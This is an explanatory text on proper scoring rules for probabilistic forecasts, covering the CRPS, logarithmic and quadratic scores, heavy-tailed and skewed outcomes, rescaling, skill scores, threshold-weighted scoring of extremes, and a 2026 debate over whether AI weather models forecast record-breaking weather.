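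*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) confirms that the CRPS is less sensitive to outliers than the logarithmic score when forecasts are normal, but notes that this is not always the case and that neither score has an upper limit. With a heavy-tailed forecast, the logarithmic score grows only with the logarithm of the outlier's distance from the forecast, while the CRPS still grows in proportion to that distance.

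Organizers can cap the logarithmic penalty, but the size of the cap is arbitrary. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflicts, uses the logarithmic score to complement the CRPS. It sorts each forecast's samples into bins and adds one sample to every bin so that none is empty. With 1,000 samples and 11 bins, the correct bin holds between 1 and 1,001 of the 1,011 samples. A forecast with only 1 there gets the maximum penalty, about 10 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats). That maximum would change with the number of samples or bins.

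Du also argues that the logarithmic score is easier to interpret. A difference of one bit means that one forecast gave the outcomes twice as much density as the other, on a geometric average. By this measure, the true mixture gave the outcomes 19% more density than the single normal. The difference also gives the rate at which a gambler using the better forecast would grow richer at odds set by the worse one. Du finds no comparably direct meaning in the CRPS, but this overlooks its interpretation as the average cost to a population of stockists. Du recommends only that evaluators always include the logarithmic score, which leaves them free to report the CRPS as well.

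### The quadratic density score

Between these two positions is a score that uses the density but cannot become infinitely bad for an ordinary forecast. For a forecast with density f, the quadratic score is

∫ f(x)² dx − 2f(y).

The first term penalizes concentration, and the second rewards density at the outcome. Without the first, the score would be improper, as Buchweitz and colleagues note. The expected score exceeds the best possible one by ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx, where g is the true density. The formula for the CRPS's excess is the same but uses CDFs. With densities, errors in the middle and at the peaks no longer cancel. In the two-peaked example, the true mixture has an expected score of −0.144 and the single normal −0.107. An evaluator would need about 84 forecasts to tell them apart, a number between those for the logarithmic score and the CRPS.

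Researchers who estimate conditional densities, meaning a separate density for each set of inputs, call the quadratic score the CDE loss. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) evaluates neural networks such as TabPFN as density estimators. Landsgesell and colleagues place the quadratic score in a family of scores with a parameter α, where α = 1 gives the quadratic score and α close to 0 gives the logarithmic score, apart from a constant. They also found that density-based scores correlate more with each other than with energy scores such as the CRPS.

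The quadratic score ignores distance, so it can rank a forecast better even when it is much further from the outcome. Two normal forecasts from Du show this, one with mean −3 and standard deviation 0.5, the other with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. If the outcome is −5, the first misses by 2 and the second by 8, yet the quadratic score is 0.56 for the first and 0.28 for the second, where lower is better. Both forecasts have almost no density at the outcome, so their scores come almost entirely from the penalty for concentration, which is larger for the narrower forecast. The CRPS (1.7 against 7.4) and the logarithmic score (8.2 against 32.9) both rank the first forecast better.

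Density scores also need a density, which many models do not produce. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compares models that output histograms, quantiles or samples. For models without their own histograms, it computes the density scores by drawing a smooth CDF through the outputs and dividing it into bins of equal width. Those scores partly reflect the smoothing, which matters most for narrow peaks.

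### Forecasting the distances of galaxies

Astronomers have long worked with multi-peaked forecasts of redshift, the amount by which the expansion of the universe has stretched a distant galaxy's light. Redshift indicates how far away the galaxy is. Measuring it accurately requires a detailed spectrum, which takes too much telescope time for large surveys. Astronomers instead estimate it from the galaxy's brightness through a few colour filters. Galaxies at very different distances can look alike through those filters, so a good forecast may need several peaks.

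In *Photometric redshift estimation via deep learning*, D'Isanto and Polsterer (2017) compared a random forest (a collection of decision trees), a neural network that used measured brightnesses, and a larger network that used images. Each model's forecast was a mixture of normal distributions. They tested the models on 85,000 quasars (extremely bright galactic centres). To compute the traditional point errors, they reduced each forecast to its mean or its main peak.

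| Model | RMSE, mean | RMSE, main peak | Median absolute deviation, mean | Median absolute deviation, main peak | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.466 | 0.564 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 0.187 |
| Brightness network | 0.465 | 0.535 | 0.156 | 0.095 | 0.190 |
| Image network | 0.411 | 0.456 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.167 |

For all three models, using the main peak instead of the mean as the point forecast made the typical error smaller and the RMSE larger. The main peak is usually close to the truth, but the error is large when the quasar's true value is near another peak. Neither measure shows whether the forecast included that other peak.

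When D'Isanto and Polsterer excluded objects with ambiguous forecasts, the image network's RMSE fell from 0.411 to 0.217. Much of its error therefore came from objects whose forecasts could not be summarised well by a single number. The exclusions were based on each model's own forecasts, so the reduced figures do not compare the models on the same quasars.

The CRPS also failed to reflect some differences between models. On a mixed set of quasars, galaxies and stars, the random forest and the brightness network both scored 0.150, but their PIT histograms looked quite different. The forest's histogram had an extreme spike in the middle, caused by the stars, which all had a redshift of exactly zero in the data. The network's histogram showed that it tended to forecast redshifts that were too low.

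D'Isanto and Polsterer also trained the brightness network once with the CRPS and once with the logarithmic score. Each version did better on the score it was trained with, and the CRPS version had the flatter PIT histogram. The logarithmic-score version's histogram got worse late in training, which may be a sign of overfitting. A single network on one dataset is weak evidence for preferring either score in general.

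*Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches for The Rubin Observatory* (Schmidt, Malz and colleagues, 2020) is a larger comparison of twelve methods on about 400,000 simulated galaxies. One method, trainZ, was designed to ignore each galaxy's appearance and always issue the overall distribution of redshifts in the training data. It beat the other eleven on the measures based on PIT values, for the same reason that a climatological weather forecast has a flat PIT histogram. It came last on the quadratic score, at −0.83, compared with −10.60 for the best method, FlexZBoost, whose developers had designed it to minimize that score.

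Any proper score can assess individual forecasts when the true distributions are unknown, because it needs only the forecast and the outcome. Schmidt and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that the CDE loss is the only such measure they know of. The CRPS, like the CDE loss, would have penalized trainZ for ignoring the data. The logarithmic score would have been awkward to use, because several methods gave zero probability to some true redshifts. For one of them, LePhare, the true redshift fell in the outermost 0.02% of the forecast distribution in nearly 5% of cases.

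A good density score does not guarantee that a method has found the separate peaks, either. The method GPz issued a single normal distribution for every galaxy and had to widen it to cover several possible redshifts. It still came third of the twelve on the quadratic score, ahead of methods that could represent more than one peak. One likely reason is that the ambiguous galaxies have little influence on the ranking. A correct normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected quadratic score of −0.28/σ, so a galaxy with one narrow peak can count ten times as much in the average as one whose redshift is ten times as uncertain.

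## How does the score behave when outcomes are skewed or differ greatly in size?

The log-normal outcome that reversed the rankings of MSE and MAE has a median of 1, a mean of 1.65 and a variance of 4.67. If a forecaster issues exactly this distribution, the expected CRPS is half the expected distance between two independent outcomes, which is

e^(1/2) · (2Φ(1/√2) − 1) = 1.65 × 0.520 = 0.858,

where Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. The table compares this forecast with three others. The CRPS figures for the two normal forecasts come from numerical integration.

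| Forecast | Expected MSE | Expected MAE | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| True log-normal | 4.67 | 1.13 | 0.858 |
| Normal, mean 1.65, standard deviation 2.16 | 4.67 | 1.26 | 0.979 |
| Normal, mean 1.25, standard deviation 1.10 | 4.83 | 1.15 | 0.892 |
| Certain of 1.65 | 4.67 | 1.26 | 1.263 |

The first normal forecast has the same mean and variance as the true distribution, so it has the same MSE. But it gives a 22% chance to negative outcomes, which are impossible, and its CRPS is 14% worse than the best possible.

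The second normal forecast has the wrong mean and a much smaller spread, yet its CRPS is only 4% worse than the best possible. Fitting a symmetric distribution to skewed data by minimizing the CRPS may therefore produce a mean that is too low. That would be a problem for a coffee roaster who adds up monthly means to set a yearly budget.

Shifting a forecast up or down by the same amount raises the expected CRPS equally, even if the forecast is skewed. But Buchweitz and colleagues found that the logarithmic score penalized upward shifts more than downward ones in right-skewed forecasts of Covid-19 deaths. The log-normal is an extreme case. The expected logarithmic score stays finite when the forecast is shifted down but becomes infinite when it is shifted up, because the forecast then has no density just above zero, where some outcomes fall.

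### What one very large outcome does

Suppose the log-normal outcome is 20 on one occasion and 200 on another. The squared error of the mean rises from 337 to 39,343, a factor of about 117, while the CRPS of the true distribution rises from 17.5 to 197.5, a factor of about 11.

When the outcome is far above the forecast, the slope of the CRPS with respect to the outcome approaches 1, so the score is close to the outcome minus a constant. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, showing that the scores of very large outcomes have the same kind of tail as the outcomes.

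Rare outcomes can still have a large effect on the average CRPS, but a much smaller one than on the average squared error. For log-normal outcomes, the largest 1% contribute 15% of the expected CRPS, compared with 49% of the expected squared error of the mean forecast.

### Tail indices of 3, 1.5 and 0.8

If an outcome Y has tail index a, the expected value of |Y|^p is finite when p is less than a and infinite when p is greater. Squared error grows with the square of the outcome, while the CRPS grows in proportion to the outcome. A finite expected score therefore requires a tail index above 2 for squared error but only above 1 for the CRPS.

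Margins of error for an average score usually rely on a normal approximation, which requires the scores to have finite variance. This doubles both thresholds, so the tail index must be above 4 for squared error and above 2 for the CRPS.

For example, suppose outcomes follow a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed model, in which the chance of exceeding x is (1 + x/a)^(−a). A formula from Taillardat and colleagues gives the expected CRPS when the forecast is the true distribution.

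| Tail index | Expected squared error of the mean | Expected CRPS | Behaviour of the average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.75 | 0.90 | Settles at the usual rate |
| 1.5 | infinite | 2.25 | Settles slowly |
| 0.8 | infinite | infinite | Keeps growing |

When outcomes have a tail index of 3, halving the typical error in the average CRPS takes about four times as many outcomes, while halving it in the average squared error takes about eight times as many. With an index of 1.5, halving the error in the average CRPS takes about eight times as many outcomes, and the average squared error never converges. With an index of 0.8, the average CRPS typically doubles each time the number of outcomes increases 16-fold.

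Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, derived similar conditions for the energy score with exponent β. They scored only observations above a high threshold, after dividing them by that threshold. The average score converges if the tail indices of the outcome and the forecast both exceed β, and the normal approximation works if the outcome's index also exceeds 2β. An exponent of 0.3 would therefore be low enough for a tail index of 0.8. They recommend the logarithmic score as a convenient default for ranking tail models, because with Pareto forecasts it meets the conditions at every tail index.

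Heavy tails distort a comparison of two forecasters less when the evaluator subtracts one's CRPS from the other's case by case, as Lindgren suggests. The normal forecast with the correct mean and variance scores 0.38 better than the true distribution when the log-normal outcome is 20 and 0.36 better when it is 200, so the gap has stopped growing. Over the same range, the gap in squared error between forecasting the median and forecasting the mean rises from 24 to 258.

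Comparing forecasts by their score differences can work even when the tail index is 0.8, because the expected difference between a forecast F and the true distribution G is the integral of (F(x) − G(x))². If the forecast's tail is no heavier than the true one, the squared gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/x^1.6, so the expected difference is finite and favors the true distribution. However, that difference may be too small to detect. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) shows that no proper score can reliably separate distributions with different tail indices.

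### When one product outweighs ten

Even without heavy tails, a few quantities can also dominate the average score if they are much larger or less predictable than the others. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of eleven products, all normally distributed. Ten have a standard deviation of 1 and the other has a standard deviation of 100. A correct normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, so the first ten products contribute 5.6 in total and the eleventh contributes 56.4. The eleventh product therefore accounts for 91% of the summed CRPS, compared with 99.9% under squared error.

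Differences in size between products can decide which forecaster scores better overall. Suppose Ana's forecasts are perfect for the ten small products, but her standard deviation for the large one is 50% too high. Ben's forecast is perfect for the large product, but his standard deviation for every small one is 50% too low. Ana's summed CRPS is 2.79 above the best possible and Ben's is only 0.46 above, so Ben scores better even though he got ten products wrong and Ana got one wrong.

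David Bolin and Jonas Wallin describe this problem in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*. In one of their examples, a regression model predicts the number of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Removing the roughly 20 segments with the highest predicted counts halves the average CRPS.

When a few cases dominate the average CRPS, the score also makes less use of the remaining data. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 observations each, with a spread that changed over time. They compared the true model with two others, one whose base standard deviation was slightly too high and one whose base standard deviation was slightly too low. The CRPS ranked the true model first considerably less often than the logarithmic score did, because a few volatile periods largely determined the average CRPS.

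Whether large cases should dominate depends on the consequences of the errors. If a surplus kilogram costs the same whatever the product, the summed CRPS weights the products correctly. Bolin and Wallin give a similar example with disease counts, where weighting every county equally would give each person in a small county more weight. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) describes the opposite case. Towns build their drains for the rainfall they usually get, so an accurate forecast of extreme rain may matter as much in a dry area as in a wet one.

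### Scoring the logarithm of the outcome

One remedy is to take logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS. For positive quantities, this is the same as dividing the squared gap at each threshold by x:

∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx / x.

After a log transformation, the range from 10 to 20 counts as much as the range from 1,000 to 2,000. The score remains strictly proper, because the transformation keeps values in the same order and does not depend on the forecast or the outcome. The transformation also avoids infinite moments, since the logarithm of a Pareto outcome has an exponential tail whatever the tail index.

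After the log transformation, the score measures the factor by which a forecast missed rather than the number of units. On the original scale, doubling every figure in the roaster's sales forecast raised the expected score more than halving every figure did. On the log scale, both errors raise it from 0.28 to 0.53.

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends scoring the logarithm of case counts as a complement to the usual scores for epidemics. Infections tend to grow exponentially, so an error in the logarithm of the case count reflects an error in the forecast growth rate. On the original scale, the score penalises underestimating the growth rate less than overestimating it by the same amount.

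Seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub predicted cases and deaths in 32 locations between March 2021 and December 2022. On the original scale, their weighted interval scores, which approximate the CRPS from a set of quantiles, rose almost in proportion to the size of the forecast. For cases two weeks ahead, a median forecast ten times higher went with a score about 7.5 times higher. Taking logarithms removed most of this pattern.

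For a single date and place, the models' rankings were similar on both scales, but their average rankings changed considerably because the log scale weights dates and places differently. Missing a wave's peak greatly worsened scores on the original scale, while missing the start of a new wave mattered more on the log scale. The hub's combined forecast ranked first on both scales. For cases, the ILM-EKF model ranked higher on the log scale because its overestimates counted for less, and the hub's simple baseline ranked lower because it often put substantial probability on zero.

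The main difficulty with taking logarithms is small numbers. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count first. When they added 0.001 instead, the smallest locations received the most weight, and with a very large constant the weights were close to those on the original scale. Forecasts that allow negative values, such as the normal forecasts in the first table, cannot be scored on the log scale because negative numbers have no real logarithm.

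The order of operations also matters, because taking the logarithm of the CRPS *after* computing it makes the score improper. Bosse and colleagues showed this with the same log-normal outcome, whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. Among log-normal forecasts with the right median, the one with a log-scale standard deviation of 0.9 had the best expected score.

### Dividing by a scale factor

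An evaluator can instead divide each product's CRPS by a measure of its usual sales, such as last year's average. The score stays strictly proper as long as the evaluator fixes the divisor before the outcome is known and does not let it depend on the forecast. Bosse and colleagues mention population size and past observations as suitable divisors for epidemics. However, the evaluator has to choose the divisor, and one based on a year of unusually low sales could give a product too much weight.

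Dividing the CRPS by the eventual outcome favours forecasts that are too low, because it gives more weight to errors on small outcomes. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues note that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. For the log-normal outcome with median 1, the forecast with the best expected score after this division would be a log-normal with a median of 0.37.

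Dividing the score by the forecast's own standard deviation also makes it improper. For a standard normal outcome, the correct forecast has an expected score of 0.564, but a forecaster could lower this towards 0.234 by making the forecast ever wider.

### The scaled CRPS

Bolin and Wallin found a way to divide by the forecast's own spread without rewarding vagueness. With lower scores better, their scaled CRPS is

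E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the distance to the outcome relative to the forecast's spread. The second penalizes spread, so widening the forecast eventually stops paying. The score is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean and some spread.

This table shows how far Ana's and Ben's summed scores are above the best possible sum under several rules. The numbers can be compared within each row but not between rows.

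| Score | Ana (large product 50% too wide) | Ben (ten small products half as wide as they should be) |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 2.79 | 0.46 |
| CRPS ÷ each product's true standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.05 | 2.35 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.13 | 8.07 |

Every rule except the ordinary CRPS ranks Ana first. The scaled CRPS penalizes Ben much more heavily than simple division does, because it changes the balance between wide and narrow forecasts as well as between products. For a normal outcome, its penalty is 0.23 for halving the forecast's standard deviation and 0.14 for doubling it, whereas the ordinary CRPS penalizes doubling more.

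The scaled CRPS also cannot score a point forecast or an ensemble whose members all agree, because either would require dividing by zero. Bosse and colleagues also point out that it is not a measure of relative error and is harder to interpret than the CRPS. It still grows in proportion to a distant outcome, so it does not remove the problem of infinite moments. To handle outliers, Bolin and Wallin propose a different proper score that caps every distance in the CRPS at a chosen limit, but this score barely distinguishes between misses of different sizes beyond that limit.

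### Skill relative to a reference forecast

A skill score compares a forecaster with a simple reference, such as last year's sales:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average CRPS) / (reference's average CRPS).

A skill of 0.2 means the forecaster's average score is 20% lower than the reference's. Skill has no units and is easy to explain, but large cases can still dominate the two averages it compares, as the large product would in the eleven-product example. To count products equally, an evaluator has to calculate skill for each product over many periods and then average the results.

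Skill scores are generally improper, because the reference forecast's score depends on the outcome. Suppose the result will be 0 or 10 with equal chance, and the reference forecast gives 10 a one-in-three chance. Its CRPS is 1.11 if the result is 0 and 4.44 if it is 10. If an evaluator divides the forecaster's CRPS by the reference's in each case and averages the ratios, errors count four times as much when the result is 0. A forecaster who believes the chances are equal would then do best by giving 0 an 80% chance.

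The incentive is much weaker when the evaluator divides a forecaster's long-run average score by the reference's, because a single outcome barely changes the reference's average. If all forecasters predict the same cases, dividing by the same reference average also leaves their ranking unchanged. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that skill scores are strictly speaking improper, but describe their use as established and largely unproblematic.

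### A study of 6,761 expert forecasts

Experts often answer questions in different units, such as metres and micrograms, so their CRPS values cannot sensibly be added. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, tried to solve this with a scale-invariant version of the CRPS. They used 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies, covering 580 quantities whose true values were known. Each expert gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and Nane and Cooke interpolated the rest of the distribution.

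Their version replaces the outcome with its PIT value v, the forecast CDF at the outcome, and scores v against a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The result is

1/3 − v + v²,

which is lowest when the outcome falls on the expert's median. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that this score is not proper. An expert could do very well by giving an enormously wide distribution with a sensible median, since every outcome would then fall near the 50% quantile.

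They therefore used it to test calibration, which they call statistical accuracy, and measured informativeness separately. The test adds up an expert's scores and converts the total into a p-value, the probability of a total at least that bad if the expert were calibrated. They compared this test with the one in Cooke's "Classical Model", which counts how many outcomes fall between each pair of quantiles.

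The new test was more lenient, with an average log p-value of −2.76 compared with −3.47 for the Classical Model. Much of the difference came from experts whose forecasts were consistently too high or too low. The new score is the same for outcomes at the 40% and 60% quantiles, so it cannot detect this kind of bias. Among the 70 experts whose outcomes fell equally often above and below their medians, the gap was much smaller (−2.50 compared with −2.68).

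The new test can fail to detect forecasts that are clearly too low. For example, if ten outcomes all fall at an expert's 75% quantile, the new test gives a p-value of about 0.8, while the Classical Model gives about 0.001.

This leniency comes from Nane and Cooke's modification of the CRPS, although they attribute it to the CRPS itself. The ordinary CRPS penalizes forecasts that are consistently too high or too low, because it measures the distance to the outcome in its original units.

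The modified score was still useful for combining experts. When Nane and Cooke weighted experts by their p-values on the new test, the median percentage error across the 49 studies was 65%, compared with 84% when they weighted all experts equally. The best-calibrated version of the Classical Model had a median error of 60%, but they had tuned its weights on the same data.

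## Can the score judge forecasts of extreme events?

The CRPS gives little weight to errors about rare events because it squares differences between probabilities, and those differences are small in the tails. Suppose a river has a 1% chance of rising above some level and a forecaster gives it 0.1%. The forecast understates the risk tenfold but adds only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to the expected CRPS per unit of river level. Forecasting 45% where the true chance is 50% adds 0.0025, about 31 times as much. If these were forecasts of two yes-or-no events, the logarithmic score would penalize the first error more, with an expected penalty of 0.014 compared with 0.005 for the second.

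The coffee roaster's log-normal forecast gives a 1% chance of selling more than 320 kilograms. Suppose another forecaster agrees with it up to that point but rules out higher sales by moving the last 1% of the probability to exactly 320. The expected CRPS, which was 31.3 kilograms, rises by about 3 grams.

### A wrong tail can score almost as well as the right one

Taillardat and colleagues proved that a forecast's expected CRPS can be arbitrarily close to the best possible even though the forecast has the wrong kind of tail, meaning that its probabilities for very large outcomes do not stay in proportion to the true ones.

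A forecast can badly misjudge extreme events and still score almost as well as the true distribution. Suppose insurance claims, in thousands of euros, follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A forecaster issues a mixture of 99.9% of this distribution and 0.1% of a generalized Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2. The forecast probability of a claim above 20 is about 8 in a million, which is 4,000 times too high, and this ratio grows for larger claims. But the forecast CDF differs from the true one by only a thousandth of the difference between the two components' CDFs. The increase in expected CRPS depends on the square of that difference, which introduces a factor of one millionth. The expected CRPS therefore rises from 0.5 by only about 0.00000006.

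Taillardat and colleagues also give an example in which the whole forecast is wrong. Outcomes follow a generalized Pareto distribution with a tail index of 10 (a shape parameter of 0.1) and a scale of 1. One forecaster halves both the shape and the scale, and another doubles them. The expected scores below come from the formula in their 2019 preprint.

| Forecast | Chance given to an event with a true chance of 1% | 99% quantile | Expected CRPS |
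|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 5.8 | 0.585 |
| Both parameters halved | 0.01% | 2.6 | 0.678 |
| Both parameters doubled | 10% | 15.1 | 0.794 |

The preprint puts both wrong forecasts at "around .7" and concludes that the score cannot be used to distinguish them. Its own formula contradicts this, because the doubled forecast exceeds the best possible score by more than twice as much as the halved one does. It is true, however, that some opposite errors get the same score. A forecaster who sets both parameters about 63% too high has the same expected CRPS as one who halves them, although the first gives the 1% event a 6% chance and the second gives it a 0.01% chance. Someone who saw only the two average scores could not tell which forecaster had overstated the risk.

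The authors of *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb, extended the result from the CRPS to every proper score. Let G be the true distribution, H one with a heavier tail, and F a mixture with a small share λ of H and the rest G. If outcomes followed F, propriety would guarantee that F scored at least as well as G. Splitting both expected scores into the part from G and the part from H, and using the fact that nothing beats H when outcomes follow H, gives

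S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) · (S(G, H) − S(H, H)).

The last bracket is a fixed number, provided it is finite, so the penalty for issuing F shrinks to zero with λ. But F has the same tail index as H for any positive λ, because the heavier tail eventually dominates. Switching to the logarithmic score does not help. The mixture's density is never less than 1 − λ times the true density, so the expected penalty for a 0.1% share of H is at most 0.001.

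Brehmer and Strokorb show that the tail index has no consistent error measure, so asking forecasters for it directly does not work either. The same is true of the largest possible outcome. The variance also has no consistent error measure, but an evaluator can ask for the mean and the mean square and calculate the variance from them. Under mild conditions, the tail index cannot be calculated from any finite list of such features.

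Scoring forecasts of extremes can still be useful despite these results. Some forecasts with bad tails score well, but a proper score may detect many others. The results also concern the limiting behaviour of the tail, which is often used only to estimate less extreme quantities, such as high quantiles or expected shortfall. High quantiles have a consistent error measure, the pinball loss. Expected shortfall (the average loss in, for instance, the worst 1% of cases) has one if the forecaster also reports the matching quantile.

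### Judging only the disasters

Extremes have so little influence on the average score that evaluators may be tempted to score only the extreme cases. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop where the strawberries sell out by midday and customers complain. Someone then asks whether the forecast had predicted such high demand, but nobody asks about the forecast on days when strawberries are left over.

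*Forecaster's Dilemma* named the resulting incentive. A forecaster who expects to be evaluated only after a catastrophe does best by always predicting one, because false alarms carry no penalty.

A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues with a "state of the atmosphere" shows how strong the effect can be. In it, the ideal forecaster always issues the true distribution. Taillardat and colleagues add an "extremist" who always shifts that distribution up by 2.5.

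| Forecaster | Expected CRPS, all cases | Expected CRPS, only outcomes above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.56 | 1.68 |
| Extremist | 1.98 | 0.45 |

Outcomes above 4 occur about once in 430 cases. In those cases the outcome averages 4.4 and the ideal forecaster's mean averages 2.2, so the ideal forecast appears far too low. Raising the threshold to 5 increases the apparent shortfall to 2.7. This happens because a correct mean averages over all the outcomes that could have followed, and the evaluator has excluded the lower ones.

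Evaluators can still study a subset of cases if they choose it without looking at the outcomes. For example, Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, suggest checking calibration on occasions when the forecast probability of an extreme event was high. This probability is known before the outcome.

### Clipping the forecast and the outcome

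The threshold-weighted CRPS focuses on extremes while keeping every case. It multiplies the squared gap at each value x by a weight w(x):

∫ w(x) · (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

*Weighted scoringRules* (2023) credits it to Matheson and Winkler's 1976 article and to a 2011 paper by Gneiting and Ranjan. The most common weight is 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it. In that case, an evaluator can calculate the score in three steps:

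- move all the forecast probability below t to t itself;
- if the outcome is below t, replace it with t;
- calculate the ordinary CRPS of the clipped forecast and the clipped outcome.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a normally distributed temperature forecast, with mean 41 °C and standard deviation 1 °C, at a place where the record is 40 °C. Clipping at the record moves the 16% of the probability that lies below 40 °C to 40 °C and leaves the rest unchanged.

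| Outcome | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 43 °C | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 38 °C | 2.44 | 0.60 |
| 30 °C | 10.44 | 0.60 |

If the temperature breaks the record, the score depends on how well the forecast predicted the new temperature. If it doesn't, the forecast still receives a penalty of 0.60 for having made a record likely, so exaggeration worsens the score. This penalty is the same however far below the record the temperature stayed.

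The score is proper because the ordinary CRPS is. If outcomes follow G, clipped outcomes follow the clipped version of G, so no forecast has a better expected score than G. The weight must depend only on x, because multiplying the whole score by 1 or 0 according to whether the *outcome* passed the threshold would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

Clipping removes the random variation in the score from everything below the threshold, which would otherwise hide the error in the river forecast. The penalty for that forecast is still 0.000081 per unit. Considered alone, the 0.1% forecast is not much harder to detect than the 45% one. With the test used earlier for the two-peaked forecasts, an evaluator would need about 3,800 independent cases to detect the 0.1% forecast and 3,100 to detect the 45% one.

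The threshold-weighted score is not strictly proper, because two forecasts that differ only below the threshold get the same score. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) notes that the scores above and below a threshold add up to the ordinary CRPS, so reporting both loses no information. Another solution is to give every value some weight but give extremes more.

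An evaluator can instead keep only the part of the forecast above the threshold and rescale it so that its total probability is 1. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) explains that this ignores the forecast probability of passing the threshold, although an evaluator can add a Brier score for that event. Even then, if the outcome stays below the threshold, two forecasts with the same probability of passing it get the same score, even if one predicted more severe events.

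In one of Taillardat and colleagues' simulations, the ranking of the forecasters changed as the threshold rose, so a forecaster free to choose the threshold could pick one that favors their own forecasts. Their proof about forecasts with wrong tails also covers weighted versions of the CRPS.

### Can AI models forecast record-breaking weather?

These questions became practical in a 2026 dispute over AI weather models. Such models learn from a few decades of past weather, so it is unclear whether they can predict conditions more extreme than any in that period. Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that three of them, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, did worse on record heat, cold and wind than the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their size, and their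 errors were larger when the previous record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural difficulty in extrapolating.

Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that the evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. All three models issue a single forecast, and a model trained on squared error learns to predict the mean. Even a perfect mean forecast looks too low on days selected for being extreme, and looks worse as the selection becomes stricter. The pattern that Zhang and colleagues found could therefore appear whether or not a model can extrapolate.

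Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated a version of the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. The temperature result depended on which dataset they treated as the truth: ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, or the starting conditions for the European high-resolution forecast. On the same heat records, two days ahead, the physics-based forecast had an RMSE of 2.27 °C against ERA5, and GraphCast had 1.42 °C. Against the starting conditions, the figures were 0.87 °C and 1.40 °C, respectively. The order also reversed on days when both models had predicted a heat record, so selecting by outcome cannot be the whole explanation.

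The physics-based model's advantage for wind was more stable. It had the lowest RMSE on observed wind records regardless of which dataset defined the records or the errors. But it also raised many more false alarms. In two-day forecasts judged against ERA5, it predicted 43% of the wind records that occurred, but only 25% of the records it predicted occurred. GraphCast predicted 22% of the wind records, and 62% of its predicted records occurred. Which model is better depends on how harmful a missed storm is relative to a false alarm.

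*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reached a similar view. Physics-based models usually score better if the evaluator counts only extreme events that happened, and AI models usually score better if false alarms matter more than misses. After splitting the average scores into components, the study found that all the models contained similar amounts of information. Most of the differences between their scores came from miscalibration, which some scoring methods penalize more than others.

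Researchers can reduce the effect of miscalibration by using the same statistical method to turn each single forecast into a distribution before scoring it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) did this and then applied a threshold-weighted CRPS to temperature, pressure, wind and rain. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. However, the method fits the distributions to the same outcomes used for scoring, so a real forecasting service might not do as well.

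### Four AI ensembles and the records of 2022

The main experiment by Van Velthoven and colleagues used ensembles instead of single forecasts. It compared four AI systems with the European centre's physics-based ensemble, over land in 2022, at lead times from two to ten days. The AI systems were ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, Google's WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of the GenCast model. For every grid cell and calendar month, the researchers used the record value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2021 as the threshold. They calculated the threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases, whether or not a record was broken, and adjusted it for the different ensemble sizes.

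They repeated this for "deep" records by moving the threshold beyond the old record by multiples of the local standard deviation of that month's yearly extremes. The table shows how much the AI system reduced the score relative to the physics-based ensemble, with the threshold at the old record and two standard deviations beyond it. Negative numbers mean the AI system did worse.

| | 2 days ahead, at the record | 2 days ahead, deep records | 10 days ahead, at the record | 10 days ahead, deep records |
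|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% | 2% to 10% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% | 9% to 17% | U-Cast −4%, others better |
| Wind: ArchesWeatherGen | 19% | better | better | better |
| Wind: U-Cast | 16% | better | better | −5% |
| Wind: WeatherNext 2 | 16% | better | better | −5% |
| Wind: GenCast-mini | −29% | −37% | worse | worse |

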